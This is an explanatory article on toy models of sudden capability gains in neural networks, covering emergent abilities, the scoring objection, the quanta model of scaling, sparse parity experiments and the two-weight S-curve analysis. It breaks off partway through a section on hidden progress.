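# Toy models of sudden capability gains in neural networks

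## Sudden gains, smooth loss and the purpose of a toy model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. To train it, a program feeds it examples, measures the error in its outputs, called the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Each such adjustment is a training step. The average loss tends to fall along a smooth, predictable curve as training continues, or as engineers build larger networks and give them more data. But particular abilities often improve suddenly. A network may fail at a task for most of its training, or at every size up to some point, and then improve quickly. Toy models of these sudden gains are small artificial set-ups that reproduce them and are simple enough for researchers to work out why they happen.

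Most of the evidence about sudden gains comes from language models, which learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Given the start of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did. That is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The loss has no separate term for arithmetic or translation. Users get a model to do such tasks by phrasing them as text to continue. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a sentence that introduces the Swahili translation of a phrase and stops just before the translation.

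Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use attention heads to move information between tokens. For each token, an attention head computes weights for the earlier tokens and passes on a mixture of their information in those proportions. One head may put almost all its weight on the previous token, and another on an earlier occurrence of the same word. To see when these patterns form, researchers test checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at known points in training.

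### Smooth loss, abrupt tasks

A scaling law is the empirical rule that average loss falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of parameters or the number of training steps. For a network with N parameters a common form is

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of growth removes, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to measurements. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, each tenfold increase in size would remove about a fifth of the loss above $L_\infty$. Curves of this general kind had held over more than seven orders of magnitude by the time *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to the exceptions.

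"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the curve from the smaller models would not have predicted it. One of its dozens of examples was a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped well above chance at 13 billion parameters. In LaMDA, a family of models from Google, the jump came at 68 billion parameters.

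The difference between 13 and 68 billion parameters is a reason not to treat the threshold as a property of the task. Wei and colleagues also counted 14 tasks on which PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. They suspected that better training data and differences in architecture explained PaLM's results.

A sudden gain is a stretch of little or no progress on a task followed by a rapid rise, and its onset is the point where the rise begins. Some researchers define "emergence" more narrowly. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) also require that several tasks improve together and that the network has just acquired some structure of the data. A sudden gain can occur while the average loss falls smoothly. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 10,000, and acquiring it raises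 the probability of the right token from 0.01 to 0.5. The loss on those tokens falls by 3.9, but the average loss falls by only 0.0004, too little to notice on a graph. The smooth curve could even be made up of many small jumps at different times. A theory of sudden gains must explain why performance on the task jumps at all, and when.

### Sudden along which axis?

To study gains over training time, researchers follow a single network from checkpoint to checkpoint. A well-known case is the ability to continue repeated text, where a good guess for the next token after A B C A B is C. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describe how one set of models acquired this ability. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the models developed attention heads that look back to the first A B and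 find what followed it. Their use of earlier context improved sharply over the same period, while the overall loss curve showed a small bump.

On a graph of results against model size, each point is a different network, usually trained with a different amount of compute. Wei and colleagues plotted results mainly against training compute, but in the model families they studied, compute grew roughly in proportion to parameters, so their graphs cannot separate the effects of the two. They did not plot results against the amount of training data because many of those families used the same number of training examples at every size.

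Lubana and colleagues study the data axis. If a network almost never sees the same example twice, training time and data are the same axis, because each step adds new data. If examples repeat, training can continue without new data, so a jump along one axis need not imply a jump along the other. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) reports that in BERT, a language model from Google that fills in missing words, heads that track grammar appear sharply both as the dataset grows and during training. But the paper allows that other jumps during training may come purely from the dynamics of learning and have no counterpart in dataset size. Toy models are limited in the same way, since a theory of how many examples a network needs to infer a rule does not predict how large the network must be.

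### The scoring objection

Many of the reported jumps may come from the way researchers mark the answers. That is the case made by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the marker gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the success rate is $p^L$. For an answer of ten tokens:

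| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A modest rise in per-token accuracy, from 0.80 to 0.95, makes the model more than five times as likely to pass. At 0.50 the model has already learned a good deal, but it would most likely score zero on a test of 200 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is false, but the curves it produces look much like the published ones.

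The argument is slightly different for multiple-choice questions, because the answer is a single letter. The model gets full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) formalizes the general point by giving a model at scale $s$ a hidden score $Z_s$. If the test reports only how often $Z_s$ exceeds a threshold, the reported number can rise sharply while $Z_s$ increases gradually.

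Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but added many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They had four model sizes, and the largest gap, from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters, was a factor of 26. They then examined the jumps that others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. They checked directly whether jumps vanish under another score only for GPT-3's arithmetic and some of LaMDA's tasks, so the 92% figure does not establish that every claimed jump would. They also do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

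Wei and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They warned that exact match can hide gradual progress, and on six of their BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss improved in small models whose scores were still flat. They doubted that this fully explained the jumps, which also occurred on classification tasks, where partial credit is not an issue. The multiple-choice version of the objection is aimed at those tasks. Lubana and colleagues add that a smooth score can also mislead if it doesn't suit the task. If the correct sum is 21, counting wrong digits gives 22 and 11 the same mark, though 22 is much closer.

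### Jumps that survive a continuous score

The natural reply is to look for jumps in measures that have no threshold. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared their results on 12 datasets with their average training loss. On eight datasets, performance improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which consist of examination questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models of every size stayed at chance until their loss reached about 2.2. The turning point stayed the same when the team rescored the two examination sets using the probability of the right option and a squared-error measure called the Brier score. The Brier score improved somewhat before that point, but never beyond what a model would get by giving all four options equal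 probability.

This result also relates the axes to each other. If an ability begins when loss falls below a threshold $\eta$, the scaling law above gives the minimum model size for a fixed amount of data as $N_0(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$. But Du and colleagues found a bend in performance, which climbs gradually past the threshold. They also did not rescore the word problems, so the scoring objection still applies to those.

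Sharper jumps appear during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines Pythia, a public family of language models with many saved checkpoints. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stays very small and then rises sharply between one checkpoint and the next. That probability is continuous and concerns a single token, so neither version of the scoring argument applies. However, the models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were elementary.

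By 2025 the argument had widened from single jumps to whether anyone can forecast task performance at all. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Some of the others showed a breakthrough, but the rest got worse with scale, went up and down, or showed no trend. One task that behaved erratically in this study improved predictably with scale in another. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) offers simultaneous jumps in several continuous statistics as an answer to Schaeffer and colleagues, although none of those statistics is a score on a task. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) recalls a rival explanation, that large models are simply better at using the examples in a prompt and,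 after further training, at following instructions.

The literature of 2026 has mostly settled on a middle position. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) both argue that a well-chosen score reduces the irregularity but does not remove it. The October survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness as contested. Barez and colleagues conclude that scoring explains only some of the reported cases, and they consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. The case for real jumps is strongest for those that occur during training, in small models and on narrow tasks. It is much weaker for the claim that first attracted attention, that broad abilities appear suddenly at a certain model size.

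### What a toy model is for

Among the suggestions at the end of their paper, Wei and colleagues proposed building an artificial task out of several sub-tasks and measuring how each improves with scale. Structure-learning toy models do roughly that. A researcher writes a program that generates data according to known rules, and a small network trains on the output. The network never receives these rules, called the latent structure, and has to learn them from examples. The toy model also includes a separate rule, preferably an equation, that predicts from the structure of the data when each ability will appear.

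Ordinary text does not allow this. As Baherwani and colleagues point out, an English sentence has no single correct attention pattern, so researchers cannot make the pattern harder to find and measure how much later the ability arrives. Lubana and colleagues use an artificial language, so they know both its grammar and which things can have which properties (a man can walk, but a telephone cannot), and can test separately whether the model has learned each as training proceeds.

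A toy model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce sudden gains in a network that learns from data of this kind. It can also test a theory, because an experimenter can change one feature of the data, such as the number of rules, and check whether the onset moves by the predicted amount. Explanations of GPT-3's arithmetic written after the fact don't face a test like that.

Language models may or may not improve suddenly for the same reason. Real text may lack the structure in question or contain several kinds of it at once, and different mechanisms can produce the same flat-then-steep curve. A toy model is therefore relevant to real models when it implies something that researchers can look for in their checkpoints, such as the order in which abilities should arrive. Many of these papers also use the term "phase transition", as in the freezing of water. Strictly, though, a phase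 transition is a break in a mathematical function for an infinitely large system, and *Attention Head Specialization* rightly notes that finite experiments cannot establish one by themselves.

### Grokking is something else

Grokking is easy to confuse with the gains described so far because it also involves a small network, artificial data and a sudden improvement. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small datasets generated by simple algorithms. In the standard example, arithmetic with remainders, the network soon gets its training examples right but does no better than chance on examples held back for testing. Long after that, its test performance rises to near perfection.

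Grokking needs a limited training set that the network goes over many times, so that it can memorise first and generalise later. Lubana and colleagues stress that their networks are hardly ever trained on the same example twice. That leaves nothing to memorise first, so explanations of grokking that rely on a memorising phase are unlikely to apply. The loss curves also differ. In grokking, the training loss is already low when the network begins to generalise, whereas in the abrupt learning that Baherwani and colleagues describe, the training loss itself drops.

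The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Du and colleagues suggest that a language model might fit some patterns in its data, such as addition, long before it fits the whole corpus, and so might undergo something like grokking on those patterns. But Barez and colleagues find no demonstration so far that the quantitative results on grokking carry over to large-scale language model training.

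## Skills learned in order of frequency: the quanta model

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned the idea that a smooth loss curve is made up of many small jumps into a theory with testable formulas. They suppose that predicting text takes a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, such as adding two numbers or recalling a particular fact. They call each item a quantum (plural quanta), after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts. A larger network, or one trained on more data, learns skills and knowledge further down the list.

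The theory has three hypotheses. The first is that quanta are discrete, so a network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has. The second is that some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and that a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. All networks then learn quanta in the same order, so the number a network has learned determines its loss. The third is that a quantum's use frequency, the share of training examples on which it helps prediction, falls as a power of its rank. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow a similar pattern, with a few very common words and a great many rare ones.

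### From a list of skills to a power law

In symbols, the third hypothesis gives the quantum at rank k the use frequency

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The denominator is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all ranks, which makes the frequencies add up to one.

Two simplifications turn this into a loss. Each example depends on a single quantum, and learning that quantum always lowers the loss on its examples from the same value $b$ to the same value $a$. A network with the first n quanta therefore has loss $a$ on the examples that use them and $b$ on all the others:

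$$L(n) = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The last step replaces the sum with an integral, which gives a scaling law in the number of quanta, $L_\infty + C n^{-\alpha}$, with $L_\infty = a$.

The same formulas explain why the jumps don't show up in the average loss. When the network learns the nth quantum, it removes a fraction of about $\alpha/n$ of the remaining reducible loss, which is the loss above $L_\infty$. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, the tenth quantum removes about 4% of it and the hundredth about 0.4%. But the hundredth quantum lowers the loss on its own examples by as much as the first does on its own.

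The power law doesn't depend heavily on the assumption of equal improvements. Michaud and colleagues also worked out a case in which a network without a given quantum does worse on rarer material, because the best it can do is guess according to how common each answer is. The loss then follows a power law with a small logarithmic correction.

### Parameters, data and training steps

Engineers choose the number of parameters, the amount of data and the length of training, but they don't directly choose n, the number of quanta. Michaud and colleagues use a separate assumption to relate each of these three quantities to n.

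One assumption of the quanta model is that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, c. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/c quanta, and the reducible loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

For data, they assume that a network learns a quantum if the training set contains at least $\tau$ examples that use it. A training set of D examples contains about $Dp_k$ examples of the quantum at rank k, so the last one the network learns is the one for which $Dp_n = \tau$. Solving for n gives

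$$n \propto \left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}, \qquad L(D) - L_\infty \propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

This applies to a network that has capacity to spare and goes over a fixed training set many times.

If every training step uses new examples, the speed of learning, rather than the amount of data, can limit performance. A quantum that helps on few examples has little effect on the network's average adjustment at each step. Michaud and colleagues therefore assume that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to $1/p_k$. The exponent for training steps is then $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, the same as for data.

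With $\alpha = 0.4$, the value in their main experiment, the list looks like this:

| Rank of quantum | Share of examples that use it | Data needed, relative to the first | Reducible loss left after learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 1 | 68% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 25 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 630 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | 15,800 | 5% |

A network with ten times as many parameters can hold ten times as many quanta, which cuts the reducible loss by 60%. With ten times as much data, a network learns only about five times as many quanta, because most of the additional examples use skills it already has, and the reducible loss falls by 48%.

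The data half of this argument is older than the quanta model. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a program that does nothing but memorise. It receives labelled items one at a time, answers correctly on any item it has seen before, and fails on any new one. If item i turns up with probability $\theta_i$, the chance of an error after n examples is

$$E_n = \sum_i \theta_i (1-\theta_i)^n$$

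which is the probability that the next item is i and that i has not come up before, added over all items. When the probabilities follow the power law above, the error falls as $n^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. When m items are equally common, it falls exponentially, roughly as $e^{-n/m}$. The same learner thus produces different curves on different data. At any point most of the error comes from items whose probability is around 1/n, since the program has already seen the commoner ones and the rarer ones seldom come up.

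Hutter looked for the simplest model with a realistic exponent. In standard theory, the error of a model with a fixed number of parameters falls as $n^{-1/2}$ or $n^{-1}$, but researchers measure exponents smaller than 1/2 in large networks. Michaud and colleagues call Hutter's paper arguably the closest to their own. In Hutter's model, a single example is enough to learn from, so the curve from any one run depends a good deal on luck. The quanta model requires many examples of each quantum, which makes the curve steadier. It also covers network size, and a quantum can be a general procedure, such as addition, that works on examples absent from the training data.

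### Five hundred parities in one network

To test whether real training can work this way, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset in which the quanta are known in advance. The dataset, called multitask sparse parity, combines 500 sparse parity tasks. Each task is to determine whether a small, hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones.

Each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits. Exactly one of them is set to 1, and its position identifies the subtask. The other 100 are random task bits. Before training, the experimenters pick three task bits at random for each subtask, and the correct answer is the parity of those three. For example, if control bit 7 is on and subtask 7 uses task bits 12, 40 and 85, the other 97 task bits are irrelevant. The network receives only inputs and answers, so it has to learn which three bits each subtask uses.

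The subtask frequencies follow the power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. The most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. The networks were small, with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. In the main runs they trained for 200,000 steps with 20,000 new examples per step, so the rarest subtask came up about once per step. To test the effect of dataset size, the team repeatedly trained a network large enough that its size didn't matter on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples, and recorded its performance when the average test loss was lowest.

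On each subtask, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss over all 500 subtasks declined smoothly along an approximate power law. Varying the amount of data or the network size gave similar results, with each subtask having a rough threshold above which networks learned it. The results for network size were noisier, possibly because a network's random starting values affect which subtasks it learns.

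The exponents fit the theory less well. Learning time was proportional to $p_k^{-0.81}$, whereas the theory predicts $p_k^{-1}$, so a subtask that was twice as common took about 43% fewer steps instead of 50%. The average loss fell over training with an exponent of about 0.45, compared with a predicted 0.29. Using the measured 0.81 in the derivation raises the prediction only to 0.35. Some of the remaining gap probably arises because the formula assumes infinitely many quanta, while the experiment has 500. As a network approaches the last of them, its loss falls toward zero faster than any power law.

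The team found further discrepancies when they varied $\alpha$. For small $\alpha$, the loss fell faster with data than predicted. They suspect this happened because their stopping rule ended some runs before the network had learned all the subtasks it could. When they included subtasks learned after the stopping point, the number of learned subtasks grew with data approximately as the theory requires. The exponent for parameters was lower than predicted for small $\alpha$ and higher for large $\alpha$. They suggest that a network's size may affect how well it trains as well as how much it can hold.

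The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the exponents. It shows that many sudden gains can average out to a smooth curve in a real network, if the data has the right structure. It can't show that frequency decides the order of learning when skills differ in difficulty, because every subtask is a parity of three bits and so about equally hard. The theory also assumes that a network learns each parity abruptly.

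### Which tasks should improve suddenly

Every example so far has depended on one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions monogenic, by analogy with traits such as cystic fibrosis that depend on a single gene. A polygenic prediction depends on several quanta, each of which improves it somewhat.

The theory therefore predicts that performance on a task will jump if the task relies on one quantum, or on several that are close together in the order of learning, and will improve gradually if its quanta are far apart. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.4 and a task uses the quanta at ranks 100, 105 and 110. A network needs only 14% more data to learn the last of them than to learn the first, so the three improvements will look like one jump on a graph that covers several orders of magnitude. If the ranks are 10, 100 and 1,000, the last takes about 630 times as much data as the first, and performance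 improves in three well-separated steps. With dozens of quanta spread over that range, the steps would merge into a smooth climb.

On this account, the network learns every quantum abruptly, and sudden and gradual tasks differ only in which quanta they draw on. BIG-Bench tasks already had scores for "linearity" and "breakthroughness", which measure how steadily and how abruptly performance improves with scale. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the spacing of quanta explains both.

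The theory also implies that someone who could estimate how often a skill would help to predict the training text could forecast when a network will acquire it, and so when the jump will occur. This frequency can differ from how often the task itself appears. Addition, for instance, may help wherever a document contains a column of figures and a total, even if the document never poses an addition problem.

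### How could the model be wrong?

In real language models, most individual tokens improve at several model sizes, and Michaud and colleagues interpret these tokens as polygenic, meaning that predicting them depends on multiple quanta. This makes the theory hard to refute with learning curves alone. The theory attributes a jump in performance to one quantum or a tight group of them and a smooth rise to many, so it can explain any curve unless someone specifies beforehand which quanta a task needs and where they fall in the order. Michaud and colleagues call the assumption that everything a network learns is discrete probably their riskiest, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the more economical explanation. They also note that an apparent jump on a single token could be noise, since they had only one training run at each model size.

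The power law in the average loss is weak evidence too, because very different processes produce the same one. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, derives the exponent $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ from a general model in which a person, an organisation or a machine masters situations one by one, and traces the formula to earlier research on debugging, assembly and repair work. Averaging over learners who improve at different speeds produces a similar curve. So does ordinary gradient training on a smooth problem with no discrete skills, if the error shrinks quickly along some directions in parameter space and slowly along others. Novikov concludes that it is practically impossible to distinguish these mechanisms using measured curves.

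A power law in the data also does not guarantee the learning-curve exponent that the quanta model predicts. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta and Kang (2025) studied next-token prediction on text from artificial grammars and found that the frequencies of the grammar rules affect the details of the learning curve but not its large-scale exponent.

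The quanta model makes predictions that are easier to falsify than a single power law. One is that the exponents for data and parameters are linked by $\alpha_D = \alpha_N/(\alpha_N+1)$, so loss always falls more slowly with data than with network size. Michaud and colleagues compared this prediction with published exponents. Most of the values from one large study had a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, as the theory requires, but they judged the overall results too messy to support or contradict the theory.

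Another prediction concerns what happens when parameters and data are both scarce. Michaud returned to the theory in a 2026 essay, *On Neural Scaling and the Quanta Hypothesis*, from which Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, took a single law for both:

$$L(N,U) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N} + \frac{B}{U^{1/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

N is again the number of parameters and U is the number of distinct tokens in the training set, while E, A, B and $\alpha$ are constants to fit. The bracket is one divided by the number of quanta that the network can learn. The usual alternative, known as the Chinchilla law, adds one penalty for limited size and another for limited data:

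$$L(N,U) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{U^{\beta}}$$

Under the Chinchilla law, a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small network as in a large one. Under the quanta model, the same increase lowers the loss more in the large network, because the small one has little room for more quanta.

Xu and colleagues trained language models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with repeated passes over 100 to 400 million distinct tokens. The benefit of more data did grow with model size. The quanta law had a typical error of 0.013 in the loss, against 0.027 for the Chinchilla law, which has one more constant to fit. SoftQ, a modified version of the quanta law with an additional constant for how sharply the limit passes from parameters to data, had an error of 0.008. SoftQ was also best at predicting the runs on 400 million tokens from the smaller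 ones, with an error of 0.006, against 0.015 for the quanta law and 0.031 for the Chinchilla law.

This is good evidence that parameters and data limit the same underlying quantity, at least in small models that reuse their data. It doesn't support the claim that the quantity comes in discrete units, because the formula would be the same if n could take any value, and the test involved no sudden gains.

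A more direct test would change the frequency of one skill. If a network needs $\tau$ examples of a skill, doubling the share of training examples on which the skill helps should halve the total data the network needs to learn it. This test is easy to run on parities. In ordinary text, the experimenter first has to identify a quantum, which is one reason Michaud and colleagues also tried to extract a list of quanta from a trained language model.

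### When skills differ in cost

Some of the model's other assumptions are almost certainly too simple. It treats quanta as independent, so frequency alone determines the order in which they are learned. Michaud and colleagues think a hierarchy, in which some quanta depend on others, could be more realistic. The model also assumes that additional parameters only provide room for more quanta, whereas in practice larger networks also learn more from the same data. Finally, it assumes that every quantum requires the same number of parameters and the same number of examples. If rare skills required more parameters than common ones, the loss would fall more slowly with network size than $N^{-\alpha}$.

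In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that all skills take equal resources to learn, to explain one of their own results. Their language model, also called Olmo Hybrid, has 7 billion parameters, and three quarters of its layers are recurrent. A recurrent layer reads a text in order and updates a running memory, while the remaining layers use attention, as in a transformer. The model needed 49% fewer training tokens than Olmo 3, a closely comparable transformer, to reach the same accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions.

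Merrill and colleagues had proved that such a mixture can solve some problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone, including some related to running computer code. But MMLU does not consist of problems like those, so it was unclear why the additional expressive power should help there.

Their answer begins with the quanta model and adds a chance $\epsilon$ that a given architecture cannot express a given skill. The network may still learn an approximation, for example a large table of common cases, but needs T′ examples to do so where an expressible skill needs only T. If the approximation ends up working equally well, the reducible loss as a function of data is proportional to

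$$\left[(1-\epsilon)\,T^{\alpha/(\alpha+1)} + \epsilon\,T'^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+1)}\right] D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

A more expressive architecture has a smaller $\epsilon$, which lowers the factor in brackets but doesn't change the exponent. In the quanta model, this lowers the average loss on the same amount of data because the network learns more of the skills. Merrill and colleagues also consider cases in which an inexpressible skill takes up more parameters or never reaches as low a loss. They note that Michaud's essay briefly explored the extreme case of skills that an architecture can't learn at all.

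The theory was compared with scaling experiments on smaller models. The multiplier on the data term of the loss was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the uncertainty ranges did not overlap. The exponents showed no statistically clear difference between architectures. These measurements best match the version of the theory above, in which inexpressible skills need more examples but not more parameters.

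That agreement is weaker than it looks. To estimate the multiplier precisely, Merrill and colleagues fixed the exponents for parameters and data at the same value, 0.22, but the quanta model requires the data exponent to be smaller. A parameter exponent of 0.22 would imply a data exponent of 0.18. When they let the exponents vary, the transformer came close to the predicted relation. Its parameter exponent was 0.252, which implies a data exponent of 0.201, and the fitted value was 0.213. For a purely recurrent network, the data exponent was larger than the parameter exponent, at 0.227 and 0.183. All of these estimates had wide uncertainties, so they don't refute the relation either.

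If the extended theory is right, frequency alone is not enough to predict a sudden gain. A skill with use frequency $p_k$ appears after about $T/p_k$ examples in an architecture that can express it and after about $T'/p_k$ in one that cannot, so two networks trained on the same text can learn it at different points.

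## Why a single skill can be learned abruptly

The quanta model assumes that a network learns each skill in a jump, but it doesn't derive the jump from how networks train. The simplest derivation needs only two weights. Suppose a skill's strength, u, is the product of a weight a in one layer and a weight b in the next. Training should bring u up to a target value s, and the loss on examples that use the skill is ½(s − u)². The skill is used with frequency p.

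### Two weights multiplied together

Training changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the average loss:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = p\,b\,(s-u), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = p\,a\,(s-u)$$

Time t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each step. While both weights are small, both change slowly, but any growth in one speeds up the other. If they start out equal and positive, they stay equal, so a² = b² = u, and the product rule gives

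$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2pu(s-u)$$

This is the logistic equation, familiar from models of population growth. It implies that ln[u/(s − u)] rises at a constant rate of 2ps, so from a starting value of $u_0$ the strength follows an S-curve:

$$u(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)e^{-2pst}}$$

With s = 1 and $u_0$ = 0.001, the skill reaches half strength at ln(999)/(2p), or about 3.5/p, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.2/p. At a learning rate of 0.1, a skill that helps on 1% of examples takes about 3,450 steps to reach half strength and about 2,200 steps to rise from 10% to 90%. Both figures are ten times as large for a skill that helps on only 0.1% of examples, so the network learns rarer skills later and more slowly.

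The length of the plateau also depends on the starting value, as the table shows for s = 1. The last row of the table is for a skill that depends on a single weight, which changes at the rate p(s − u).

| Starting value | Time to 10% | Time to 50% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2/p | 2.3/p | 3.4/p |
| 0.001 | 2.4/p | 3.5/p | 4.6/p |
| 0.000001 | 5.8/p | 6.9/p | 8.0/p |
| Single weight, from 0 | 0.1/p | 0.7/p | 2.3/p |

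The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2/p in every row. Multiplying two weights delays the rise but doesn't speed it up. The delay makes the curve look abrupt, especially on the logarithmic time axes that researchers often use. With two weights and a starting value of 0.001, the training time less than doubles during the rise, whereas with a single weight it grows by a factor of 22.

The S-curve is continuous, and the skill's strength grows even during the plateau. By time 2/p, the strength has grown about fiftyfold, from 0.001 to 0.052, but the loss on the skill's examples has fallen by only 10%.

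The delay disappears if one of the weights starts large. If a is 1 when b is 0, b grows at full speed from the first step. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the way the weights speed up each other's growth a "dynamical feedback principle" and use it to explain several other phenomena, including grokking. They argue that researchers should learn all they can from models of this kind, where multiplying layers is the only source of nonlinearity, before turning to more realistic ones. They concede that explaining some phenomena may require the nonlinear functions that real networks apply between layers.

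### An S-curve for every skill

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, applied the two-weight equation to multitask sparse parity, the dataset that Michaud and colleagues designed. They give each subtask k a skill function $g_k$, which is +1 or −1 according to the correct parity when the input belongs to subtask k, and 0 otherwise. The model's output is

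$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k b_k\, g_k$$

Only one skill function is nonzero on any input, so the skills don't interact and each follows its own S-curve. When use frequencies follow the power law of the quanta model, the average loss scales with training time, data and parameters by the same exponents as in that model. The solvable model adds an exponent for compute, which Nam and colleagues define as training time multiplied by N. The best use of a fixed amount of compute is to train just long enough to learn the Nth skill, which takes a time proportional to $N^{\alpha+1}$. Compute then grows as $N^{\alpha+2}$, and the loss falls as compute raised to the power −α/(α+2).

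These exponents don't depend on the S-curve. Nam and colleagues show that a model with a single weight per skill, and therefore no plateau, follows the same scaling laws. So finding the predicted exponents in a real network isn't evidence that it learns its skills abruptly.

The timing of individual skills is a better test. The solvable model has the skill functions built in, whereas a real network has to learn which bits matter. To account for this, the team fitted three constants to a network with one hidden layer that learned a single parity task. They then used those constants to predict how such networks would learn five tasks, each the parity of three out of 32 bits, with α = 0.6.

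The training-time constant slows the S-curve by a factor of 22. The data constant is 800 examples per skill. With $d < 800$ examples, the predicted strength is $1-\sqrt{1-d/800}$ of the target, so half the necessary examples give only 29% of the target strength. The network-size constant is four hidden neurons per skill, and the model assigns neurons to the most common skill first.

The predictions matched the order and approximate position of all five rises along each axis. But during training, the network's skills took longer than predicted to reach full strength, because several neurons contributed to each skill and some of them lagged behind. With little data on a skill, the network learned even less than the formula predicts, so the skill's rise was more abrupt. Results were noisiest when network size varied. With ten neurons, the model predicts two complete skills and half of a third.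 Most of the ten networks did learn two skills almost completely and the third in part, but one learned the fourth skill instead of the third, and another failed to learn the second. In a transformer trained on five tasks with α = 0.9, skill k began to emerge at a time proportional to $k^{1.9}$, as predicted.

Multiplying weights explains abruptness only over training time. A version of the model with single weights reproduces the results for data and network size equally well, because those results follow from the assumption that each skill needs 800 examples or four neurons. The model does not explain why a network needs that many.

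The S-curve also shows that the quanta model's first hypothesis, that a network either has a skill or lacks it, is only approximately true. Nam and colleagues point out that a network finishes one skill before starting the next only if the starting values are small enough. With α = 0.4 and a starting value of 0.001, the third skill is already past 10% when the second reaches 90%. When the hundredth skill reaches 90%, the 160th has reached 10%, so about 60 skills are partly learned at once. Separating even the tenth skill from the eleventh would require a starting value below $10^{-14}$. The theory supports a plateau followed by a rise of finite width, and these rises overlap heavily among the rarer skills.

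### Progress that the loss does not show

The factor of 22 stands for the time a network takes to find the relevant bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied this search by training networks on one sparse parity task at a time. In this task, a partly correct guess at the relevant bits is no better than chance. If the answer depends on three bits, for example, the parity of two of them matches the answer only half the time.

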